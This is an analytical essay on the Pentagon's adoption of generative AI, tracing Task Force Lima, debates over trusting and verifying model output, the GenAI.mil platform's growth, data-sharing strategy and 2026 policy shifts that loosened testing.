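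Streilein's most specific concern was that sensitive information typed into a commercial chatbot goes to the company that runs the model, and so "has basically been leaked". Staff could experiment with harmless unclassified data, but many of the most useful ideas involved sensitive data. The CDAO was therefore studying what it would take to host its own model at various levels of classification. Streilein said nobody yet knew which model was right or how large it had to be, and he found the department's work on smaller models for focused tasks "very promising".

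By March 2024 Lugo was more definite. He thought it pointless for the government to compete with the few companies that could build the largest models, which he estimated cost about half a billion dollars each. He thought it better to bring those companies' models inside the Pentagon's networks, although he did not rule out smaller models built for particular purposes.

Streilein was describing two problems that people tend to conflate when they talk about "trust." A user has to trust that the system will keep information secret and that its answers are right. Secure hosting can solve the first problem, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to hallucinate.

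### "Not a tool, but a teammate"

Streilein sounded bolder at the 2024 Adobe Government Forum, where he said, "We're entering an era where AI is not a tool, but a teammate" (GovCIO Media, *DHS, DOD Officials*, 2024). His reason was that people can now "converse with our data". He thought seeing AI as a teammate would make users feel empowered, which would change much of what officials do. He said staff could use generative AI to make probabilistic assessments of information in intelligence analysis and to simplify routine work in the back office.

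The comparison has some basis, since users can ask follow-up questions, object to answers or request another draft, as they would with a colleague. But a human teammate who speaks fluently about a subject usually knows something about it, whereas a language model can be equally fluent when it is wrong. Calling the model a "teammate" encourages users to trust it as they would a person, and Streilein had co-written a 2021 submission to NIST that listed overconfidence as a risk.

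At the same event he qualified the idea of AI as a teammate, warning agencies not to cede control or responsibility to an algorithm and telling officials that "you are accountable as the human making the decision". The rule is sound, but it only assigns responsibility after a mistake, and an accountable officer may still be unable to spot a false sentence.

In March 2024, the task force's partners ran a test relevant to the claim. During an exercise called GIDE IX, several military commands had very little time to recommend a route for moving supplies. Some participants had a generative AI tool that let them check its sources, and others did not. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the exercises, called this a single-blind test. He said the exercises had shown that language models were valuable for finding information and writing first drafts but were no panacea. He gave no figures,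 so his account supports using AI as an assistant but doesn't show how much it improved decisions.

### Martell on the effort of checking

Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO until spring 2024, was more guarded in public. In an August 2023 television interview, which the task force later quoted in its briefing, he liked the science but said of the products, "I don't think we're ready." On March 22, 2024, he told a House subcommittee that generative AI was dangerous because validating its output imposed a "very high cognitive load," according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024). He said that some research suggested hallucination would never go away, and that he was "very uncomfortable" with any output that was difficult to validate. He also regretted that the office had not made more progress in measuring the value of models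 over time, and left that task to his successor, Radha Plumb.

Simple arithmetic shows why the effort of checking matters so much. Let W be the time a person needs to do a task unaided, D the time to get a draft from the model, V the time to check it, p the probability that it needs repair, and R the time a repair takes. The model saves time on average only if

D + V + pR < W.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer needs 120 minutes to read and summarize a set of reports. The model writes a draft in 5 minutes, and half of all drafts need a 20-minute repair, which adds an average of 10 minutes per draft. If each claim links to its source, the officer can check the claims in 30 minutes, for an average total of 5 + 30 + 10 = 45 minutes. But links only help the officer check what the model wrote. To find omissions, such as the missed email in Lugo's example, the officer has to read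 the reports. If that brings checking to 100 minutes, the average total is 115 minutes, and using the model saves 5 minutes.

An officer who skips the check finishes in 5 minutes, and most days nothing goes wrong. A time-consuming check can therefore lead people to trust the AI's output too much, even when they know they are accountable.

Streilein and Martell both wanted to match the technology to suitable tasks, and both knew its limits, but they mostly stressed different things. Streilein described how the work might feel to the user, while Martell asked how much effort it would take to confirm that the answer was right. Their positions are easy to reconcile for office work, because a clerk can often check a form letter quickly.

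Streilein's example of intelligence analysis is harder to reconcile with Martell's view. A probabilistic assessment of what an adversary will do is about as hard to validate as any output could be, and Martell was uncomfortable with outputs that are hard to validate. This is not a recorded disagreement, since neither man was answering the other. The Leidos account from August 2024 is closer to Martell's caution. It describes language models as useful at that time for low-consequence jobs such as back-office tasks and updating old code.

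### The December 2024 findings and the end of the task force

By July 2024 the task force was sending recommendations to Plumb, who wanted to use them to choose experiments, set limits on AI use and plan for computing needs, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force*. Streilein left soon afterwards, before the final report.

The public version, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, found widespread opportunities in operations and administration, but said units could realize them only by experimenting. Pilot projects had already run into serious trouble when scaled up. The task force identified hallucination, poor explainability, security flaws and limited testing methods as current technical problems. It concluded that the technology would "never be perfect" and that leaders should use it only where it was well suited. It also found shortages of skilled people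 and computing power, and policies designed for buying hardware.

Its main recommendation was to keep running pilots quickly, with testers embedded in them and plain-language guidance for users. It also recommended that the department rely on commercial products where it could and save its own research for needs that companies did not meet. To stop employees from typing sensitive information into public chatbots, essentially the leak Streilein had described a year earlier, it proposed expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, two experimental chatbots that the department had secured itself.

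The CDAO recommended closing the task force and spreading its work among several offices, although it named itself as the lead for all eight remaining jobs. The task force ended in December 2024, about two months before its 18 months were up.

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over the experimental work. The CDAO set it up with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to speed the deployment of advanced AI, including the most capable commercial models. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the cell gives priority to pilots in areas the task force had identified, including finance, personnel and health records as well as command and control, weapons development, intelligence and cyber operations. This list is considerably more ambitious than the low-risk uses Lugo had begun with, and it came just after the task force had called the available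 testing methods limited.

### GenAI.mil

The largest expansion came in December 2025 with GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. By then the CDAO reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, a change that CDAO (2025) said would speed up AI adoption. Streilein had been gone for more than a year, and he is not credited with the platform.

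The Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps made GenAI.mil their default generative AI platform in January 2026, and the Air Force began to phase out NIPRGPT (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). By February every military service except the Coast Guard had adopted GenAI.mil. On August 31, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

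The platform grew very quickly. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million in June 2026. It called the June figure "daily" users, which is doubtful, because officials had counted 1.2 million separate users in total in April, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million in early July. In September, more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the 3 million workers who have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). About half a million people were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

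These numbers show that the Pentagon has largely solved the problem of access for unclassified work. They are weaker evidence of trust, since the department mandated use of the platform, and they don't measure how often the answers are right. Collins retells a story from Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon technology official, who told a short-handed team to use GenAI.mil for a report due to Congress. A week later, the team called the result its best report in five years. The team may have been right, but it was judging its own work. Glassman also said that the department had deployed 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to cope with staff cuts and the conflict in Iran. Offices that use AI because they are short-staffed will also lack people to check its output.

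### Is reliability the right basis for trust?

Most of the work described so far assumes that users should trust a model to the extent that tests show it is reliable. In August 2026, C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the Army War College, challenged that assumption in *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026). He accepts that measured reliability works reasonably well as a standard for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can, at least in principle, find out whether an identification was correct and retrain the model if it was not. He thinks the same standard works for descriptions of current conditions and for summaries.

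He argues that it works less well when a language model proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy intends. Nobody can know in advance whether such an output is true, and the outcome may not show it either. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious pattern in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer.

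Drawing on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff adds that people stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right, and their own skills may fade. A system that fails more often can be safer because its users stay alert. Pfaff would therefore judge the people and the machine together by their "fit" with the situation. Commanders would ask whether the combined system notices what matters, produces plausible explanations and corrects itself as events unfold.

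The best reply is that a prediction nobody can verify today may still belong to a large set that people can score later. Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_N for N events, and analysts later record each outcome oᵢ as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They can then calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Streilein's "probabilistic assessments" would suit this method, provided that the analysts wrote them down and the questions had clear answers. Testers can also measure the reliability of people and machines together, as GIDE IX did in a small way by comparing staff with and without the tool. Lugo's plan to set a separate standard for each use already went beyond asking whether a model was reliable in general.

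Pfaff's alternative needs such measurements too. A commander cannot tell whether a system corrects itself without some record of its errors. Pfaff's commentary also sets no threshold for adequate fit, so a commander could end up judging fit on a hunch.

The reply is convincing for tasks that recur often, such as forecasting supply needs or routine enemy movements. It is much weaker for a plan to fight a war that has not happened, against an enemy who will adapt to the plan, because there may never be enough similar cases to score. Pfaff may also be too generous about summaries. A reader can verify a summary in principle, but Martell objected to the effort this takes, and a busy officer may never check.

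## Data, training and purchasing in the Pentagon's adoption of AI

Streilein publicly described several obstacles to the Pentagon's adoption of AI besides testing and trust. Speaking to government contractors on October 6, probably in 2022, he blamed inaccessible data, disconnected projects and difficulties with purchasing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CDAO CTO William Streilein*. He said he could probably build a language translator overnight with existing tools, but wondered whether anyone could combine it with what other people were building. Over the next two years he proposed remedies for all of these problems, usually starting with data.

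### Why he started with data

At an AI conference in February 2023, Streilein said that AI "cannot do anything without data", according to GovConWire's *CDAO CTO William Streilein Stresses Importance of Data & AI Implementation*. He thought companies were well ahead of the military because their data was usually "better formed". The military sometimes didn't know which data it needed, and it understood the combat uses of AI less well. Data quality was the first of five CDAO priorities and connected them all. He used "quality" to cover everything from the origin of data to its use by a consumer, not just whether records were complete and free of noise.

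His claim is truer of some systems than of others. A program that predicts when a helicopter engine will fail must be trained on maintenance records. A commercial chatbot comes already trained, which helps explain how GenAI.mil could spread so quickly before the Pentagon had organized its own data. But the chatbot can't be used to find out how many spare rotors are in a particular warehouse unless someone connects it to the inventory.

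In a webinar on March 14, probably in 2023, Streilein said the data existed but many people couldn't get at it. According to MeriTalk, he blamed old systems, access controls and policies, but conceded that they were there "all for good reason". One remedy was to collect data in a central platform such as Advana, which draws on hundreds of the Pentagon's business systems. Streilein praised Advana but doubted that a central platform would work for all of the department's data. He preferred a federated model, which leaves data at its source and gives people access based on their role.

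His doubts about Advana have held up fairly well. The platform became a "victim of its own success", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and the department divided it into three programs under the name War Data Platform. However, officials described a somewhat different problem from the one he expected. They said Advana had accumulated many tools that did not serve the whole department.

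### Assets and products

Streilein described data as an asset in the October talk, but by early November 2023 he objected to the word. "What do you do with assets? You hoard them," he told a conference in Honolulu, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Sees Data as a Product Amid AI Development*. A product, by contrast, is something people use. In February 2024 he said he wanted every chief technology officer and chief information officer in the department to have the skills of a product manager, Federal News Network reported.

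Hawkins and Orechovesky (2023), in *Logistics for Data*, give a firing target and its coordinates as an example of a data product. Coordinates alone are of little use to another unit, which can't tell how old they are or how far to trust them. As a data product, they would come with a catalog entry that typically records:

- the author, the subject and the part of the organization responsible
- the time and area the data covers
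- the level of confidence in it, and its lineage, meaning the sources it came from
- its classification, who may receive it and the policies that govern it

An artillery officer in another unit could find the entry and request the coordinates from whoever produced them. The officer might see that the location was six hours old and came from a single drone image, and ask for a newer one. The producer could keep storing the data in any form.

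Calling data a product does not give offices a reason to supply it. Companies make products because customers pay for them, but an office that publishes target data has to describe and update it while others get most of the benefit. In February 2023, Streilein said the CDAO was trying to convince offices that sharing would benefit the whole department, which is a weak incentive for an office with its own budget and deadlines.

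### Patterns instead of standards

Streilein was also wary of forcing offices to organize data the same way. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that, at a Navy technology conference in February 2024, he said he hesitated to use the word "standards" because it sounded "a little bit draconian or a little bit top-down". He preferred "good patterns". Unlike a standard, which sets one format for everyone, a pattern is an arrangement that has worked elsewhere and that others can adapt.

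The CDAO's *Data Mesh Reference Architecture* (2024), published the following month, describes how this might work. A data mesh links separate data stores through shared services, so organizations don't have to move all their data to one place. The CDAO proposed 15 such services. One gives every object a unique identifier. Another maps each organization's vocabulary onto a central one, so the Army and Navy can keep different names for the same part. A shared catalog would let a researcher find, for example, all the iceberg data assembled over the past 20 years.

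The mesh still needs a governance group to set policies on security, documentation and interoperability that every data product must follow. Streilein's distinction is therefore one of degree, and the practical question is which rules everyone must share.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) calls for binding standards on documenting and labeling datasets. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, wrote it for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. He notes that a Navy model trained on sonar data is no use to the Army until the Army retrains it on its own data. If the two services label data differently, the retraining fails, and testers have to reformat their data before they can check the model. His case is strongest for data shared between services, where a pattern that each service adapts in its own way may not be enough.

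### The 2023 strategy and its hierarchy of needs

Data products were central to the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). The CDAO developed the strategy and Hicks unveiled it on November 2, 2023, according to the department's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). The strategy replaced an AI strategy from 2018 and a data strategy from 2020. It does not credit Streilein, but he was promoting it in Honolulu within days of its release.

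The strategy includes an "AI hierarchy of needs", a pyramid with quality data at the base, analytics and metrics in the middle, and responsible AI at the top. Martell said the order was logical, not chronological, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy*, although he also called AI without high-quality data "a fool's errand". If the Pentagon had to perfect its data before trying any AI, it would probably never start. The strategy suggests that an office wanting an advanced decision-support model could begin with a simple dashboard. The dashboard would help the office ask better questions, and using the data would help improve it.

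An appendix divides data quality into accuracy, completeness, conformity, consistency, uniqueness, integrity and timeliness, with quality judged by users' needs. For example, last week's fuel records may be good enough for a budget but useless for a convoy that leaves in an hour.

The strategy makes the teams that produce data responsible for it. But it recommends centralizing some of the platforms on which engineers develop AI, because few people know how to build safe and reliable systems.

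### AI scaffolding

Streilein called these shared resources "AI scaffolding". In *AI/ML Scaffolding and AI Assurance*, a set of slides for companies, he said the CDAO would "provide, broker, and advise on" the platforms, applications and services that other offices needed. Plumb defined scaffolding more plainly in CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024) as a development environment with computing power, labeled data, and tools for testing and managing risk.

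His slides show development as a loop. A military organization supplies data about its mission, with sensitive material removed. Companies and laboratories compete to build models from the data, and testers evaluate the results. The models that pass go into the organization's systems, and feedback from users starts the next round. The CDAO would also help with contracts, classification decisions and monitoring models in use.

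In Honolulu, Streilein said the biggest and most expensive challenge was labeling data, which people still did better than machines. He had described the same bottleneck in cyber security in 2019. Project Linchpin, the Army's program to build and deliver AI models, was one of the first pilot cases for scaffolding.

At the CSIS event, Gregory Allen put the 2025 budget request at $150 million for scaffolding and $198 million for related "foundational enablers". Together these are about 0.04% of the $800 billion he cited for the whole department. Plumb called the money a start and expected the military services to share the cost if the tools proved useful. The CDAO planned to build everything needed for one use, autonomous systems, and learn from that before expanding.

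### Training, experiments and purchasing

Streilein thought training could reduce distrust of AI. "It's not SkyNet," he said in the October talk, referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. In February 2024 the department had just launched three- to four-day executive courses at MIT, Johns Hopkins University and the Naval Postgraduate School. It was also offering 11 new kinds of position for people with data and AI skills, who might move between government and industry during their careers.

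Press accounts of his talks include no figures on what the courses achieved. A good course might make some executives more skeptical of AI.

He also wanted people to learn by trying things. He warned the Navy conference not to expect AI to be ready to use off the shelf "like a toaster", though GenAI.mil later came fairly close to that for routine office work. He thought developers should give users an early version, listen to their complaints and improve it. According to GovCIO's *DOD Tech Leaders Highlight What's Next in the AI Wave*, he preferred "iterate and learn" to "fail fast" because an experiment should leave some capability behind.

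Experiments are of limited use if the Pentagon takes years to buy what works. Under the 2023 strategy, officials were to adopt a system another part of the department already had, buy one if they couldn't, and build their own only as a last resort. The CDAO also ran Tradewinds, a purchasing route in which a company submits a video about its technology. If the CDAO selects the company's product, the process counts as a competition, which makes it easier to award a contract.

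Streilein's office managed a program for small businesses and planned to spend $23 million through it in fiscal year 2024, according to his slides in *Accelerating AI Adoption for DoD Decision Advantage*. The program's subjects included scaffolding, the data mesh and talent management.

Plumb said some prototypes should fail, so the Pentagon can't judge such efforts by how many prototypes survive.

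### Sharing data with companies and allies

On June 26, 2024, Streilein told an online event that classification was still a barrier to sharing data with industry and foreign partners (Vergun, 2024, *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*). He said the technology had existed for some time and the problem was "more of a policy challenge". Officials were discussing how to separate the parts of a dataset that needed special protection from those they could share as they were. Vergun reported that the wars in Ukraine and Israel had made these discussions more urgent.

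This seriously limits his other proposals, because a better catalog won't help an ally who isn't allowed to see the data it lists. Dividing datasets is also difficult, because several harmless records can reveal a secret when combined. One of the CDAO's 15 mesh services was supposed to suggest a higher classification in such cases. Policy may be the main obstacle, but even if the rules allowed more sharing, the Pentagon would still need reliable tools for deciding what to release.

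### The 2025 reorganization and the 2026 memorandum

In 2025 the Pentagon had the CDAO report to the research and engineering chief instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that the change could bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network in 2026 that it had made AI more prominent and let the office work faster, partly because the office no longer had to run its own business office. Mapes was defending his own organization, but he also said none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a 2026 intelligence conference that it was "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go" on digital architecture and AI (AFCEA, 2026).

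Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up data sharing in a memorandum of January 9, 2026, issued under the Pentagon's new name, the Department of War (2026). He gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver its data catalogs. The CDAO could order the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and any office that refused a CDAO request had seven days to justify the refusal.

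This is the top-down approach that Streilein had tried to avoid. Hegseth had some grounds for it, because the catalogs were delayed even though a May 2021 memorandum had required them. But that memorandum was also an order, so the delay shows the weakness of unenforced orders as much as the weakness of persuasion. The new powers also cover only cleared users, which leaves much of the problem with companies and allies unsolved.

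Hegseth kept Streilein's emphasis on experiments and quick user feedback but broke more sharply with the earlier approach on testing. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech he called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also redefined "responsible AI" to emphasize objective answers and freedom from suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

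Courtney thinks the department designed its earlier responsible-AI framework, which Hicks signed in 2022, for peacetime. He writes that the 2026 orders demand "trust at speed". He has a point about timing, because the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks and can't meet a 30-day target at that rate. But he doesn't show that the framework's principles caused the delay, and Streilein's slides list speed and agility among the things the framework was meant to preserve.

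Courtney's own examples point to a different cause. If the Air Force certifies a program that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers are not even required to read the Air Force's results, and they start from scratch.

### Can careful testing speed adoption?

If duplicated tests cause much of the delay, better testing could shorten it. Courtney proposes three levels of scrutiny. Low-risk systems such as chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Logistics and intelligence aids already certified by one service would get a 15-day review by the next service. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still go through the full process. Each model would carry a record of its training data, components and test results so later testers could build on earlier work.

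Plumb had made a similar case in 2024. The CDAO was investing in testing tools to shorten the path from prototype to deployment, and was working with the Pentagon's independent testers to find out what evidence they would need. Testing can also prevent a system from arriving quickly only for its users to refuse to rely on it. Streilein's 2019 argument about assurance implies this, and Hicks said more bluntly that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems".

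The argument is convincing for systems that several services want, since they can share the cost of one good test. It is weaker for the first test of a new weapon, which will take a long time however well the Pentagon organizes it. Courtney's figures of 72 hours and 15 days are also proposals rather than results. He expects the services to resist giving up control of certification.

Hegseth's way of measuring progress could hide the benefits of testing. He ordered monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, so a month spent on tests immediately counts against a project. A model that goes into service on day 30 and proves unreliable on day 90 looks like a success in the first report. Hegseth also asked for measures of how much the AI is used and how it affects the mission. The mission measure could reveal the failure if someone checks whether the model's answers were right.
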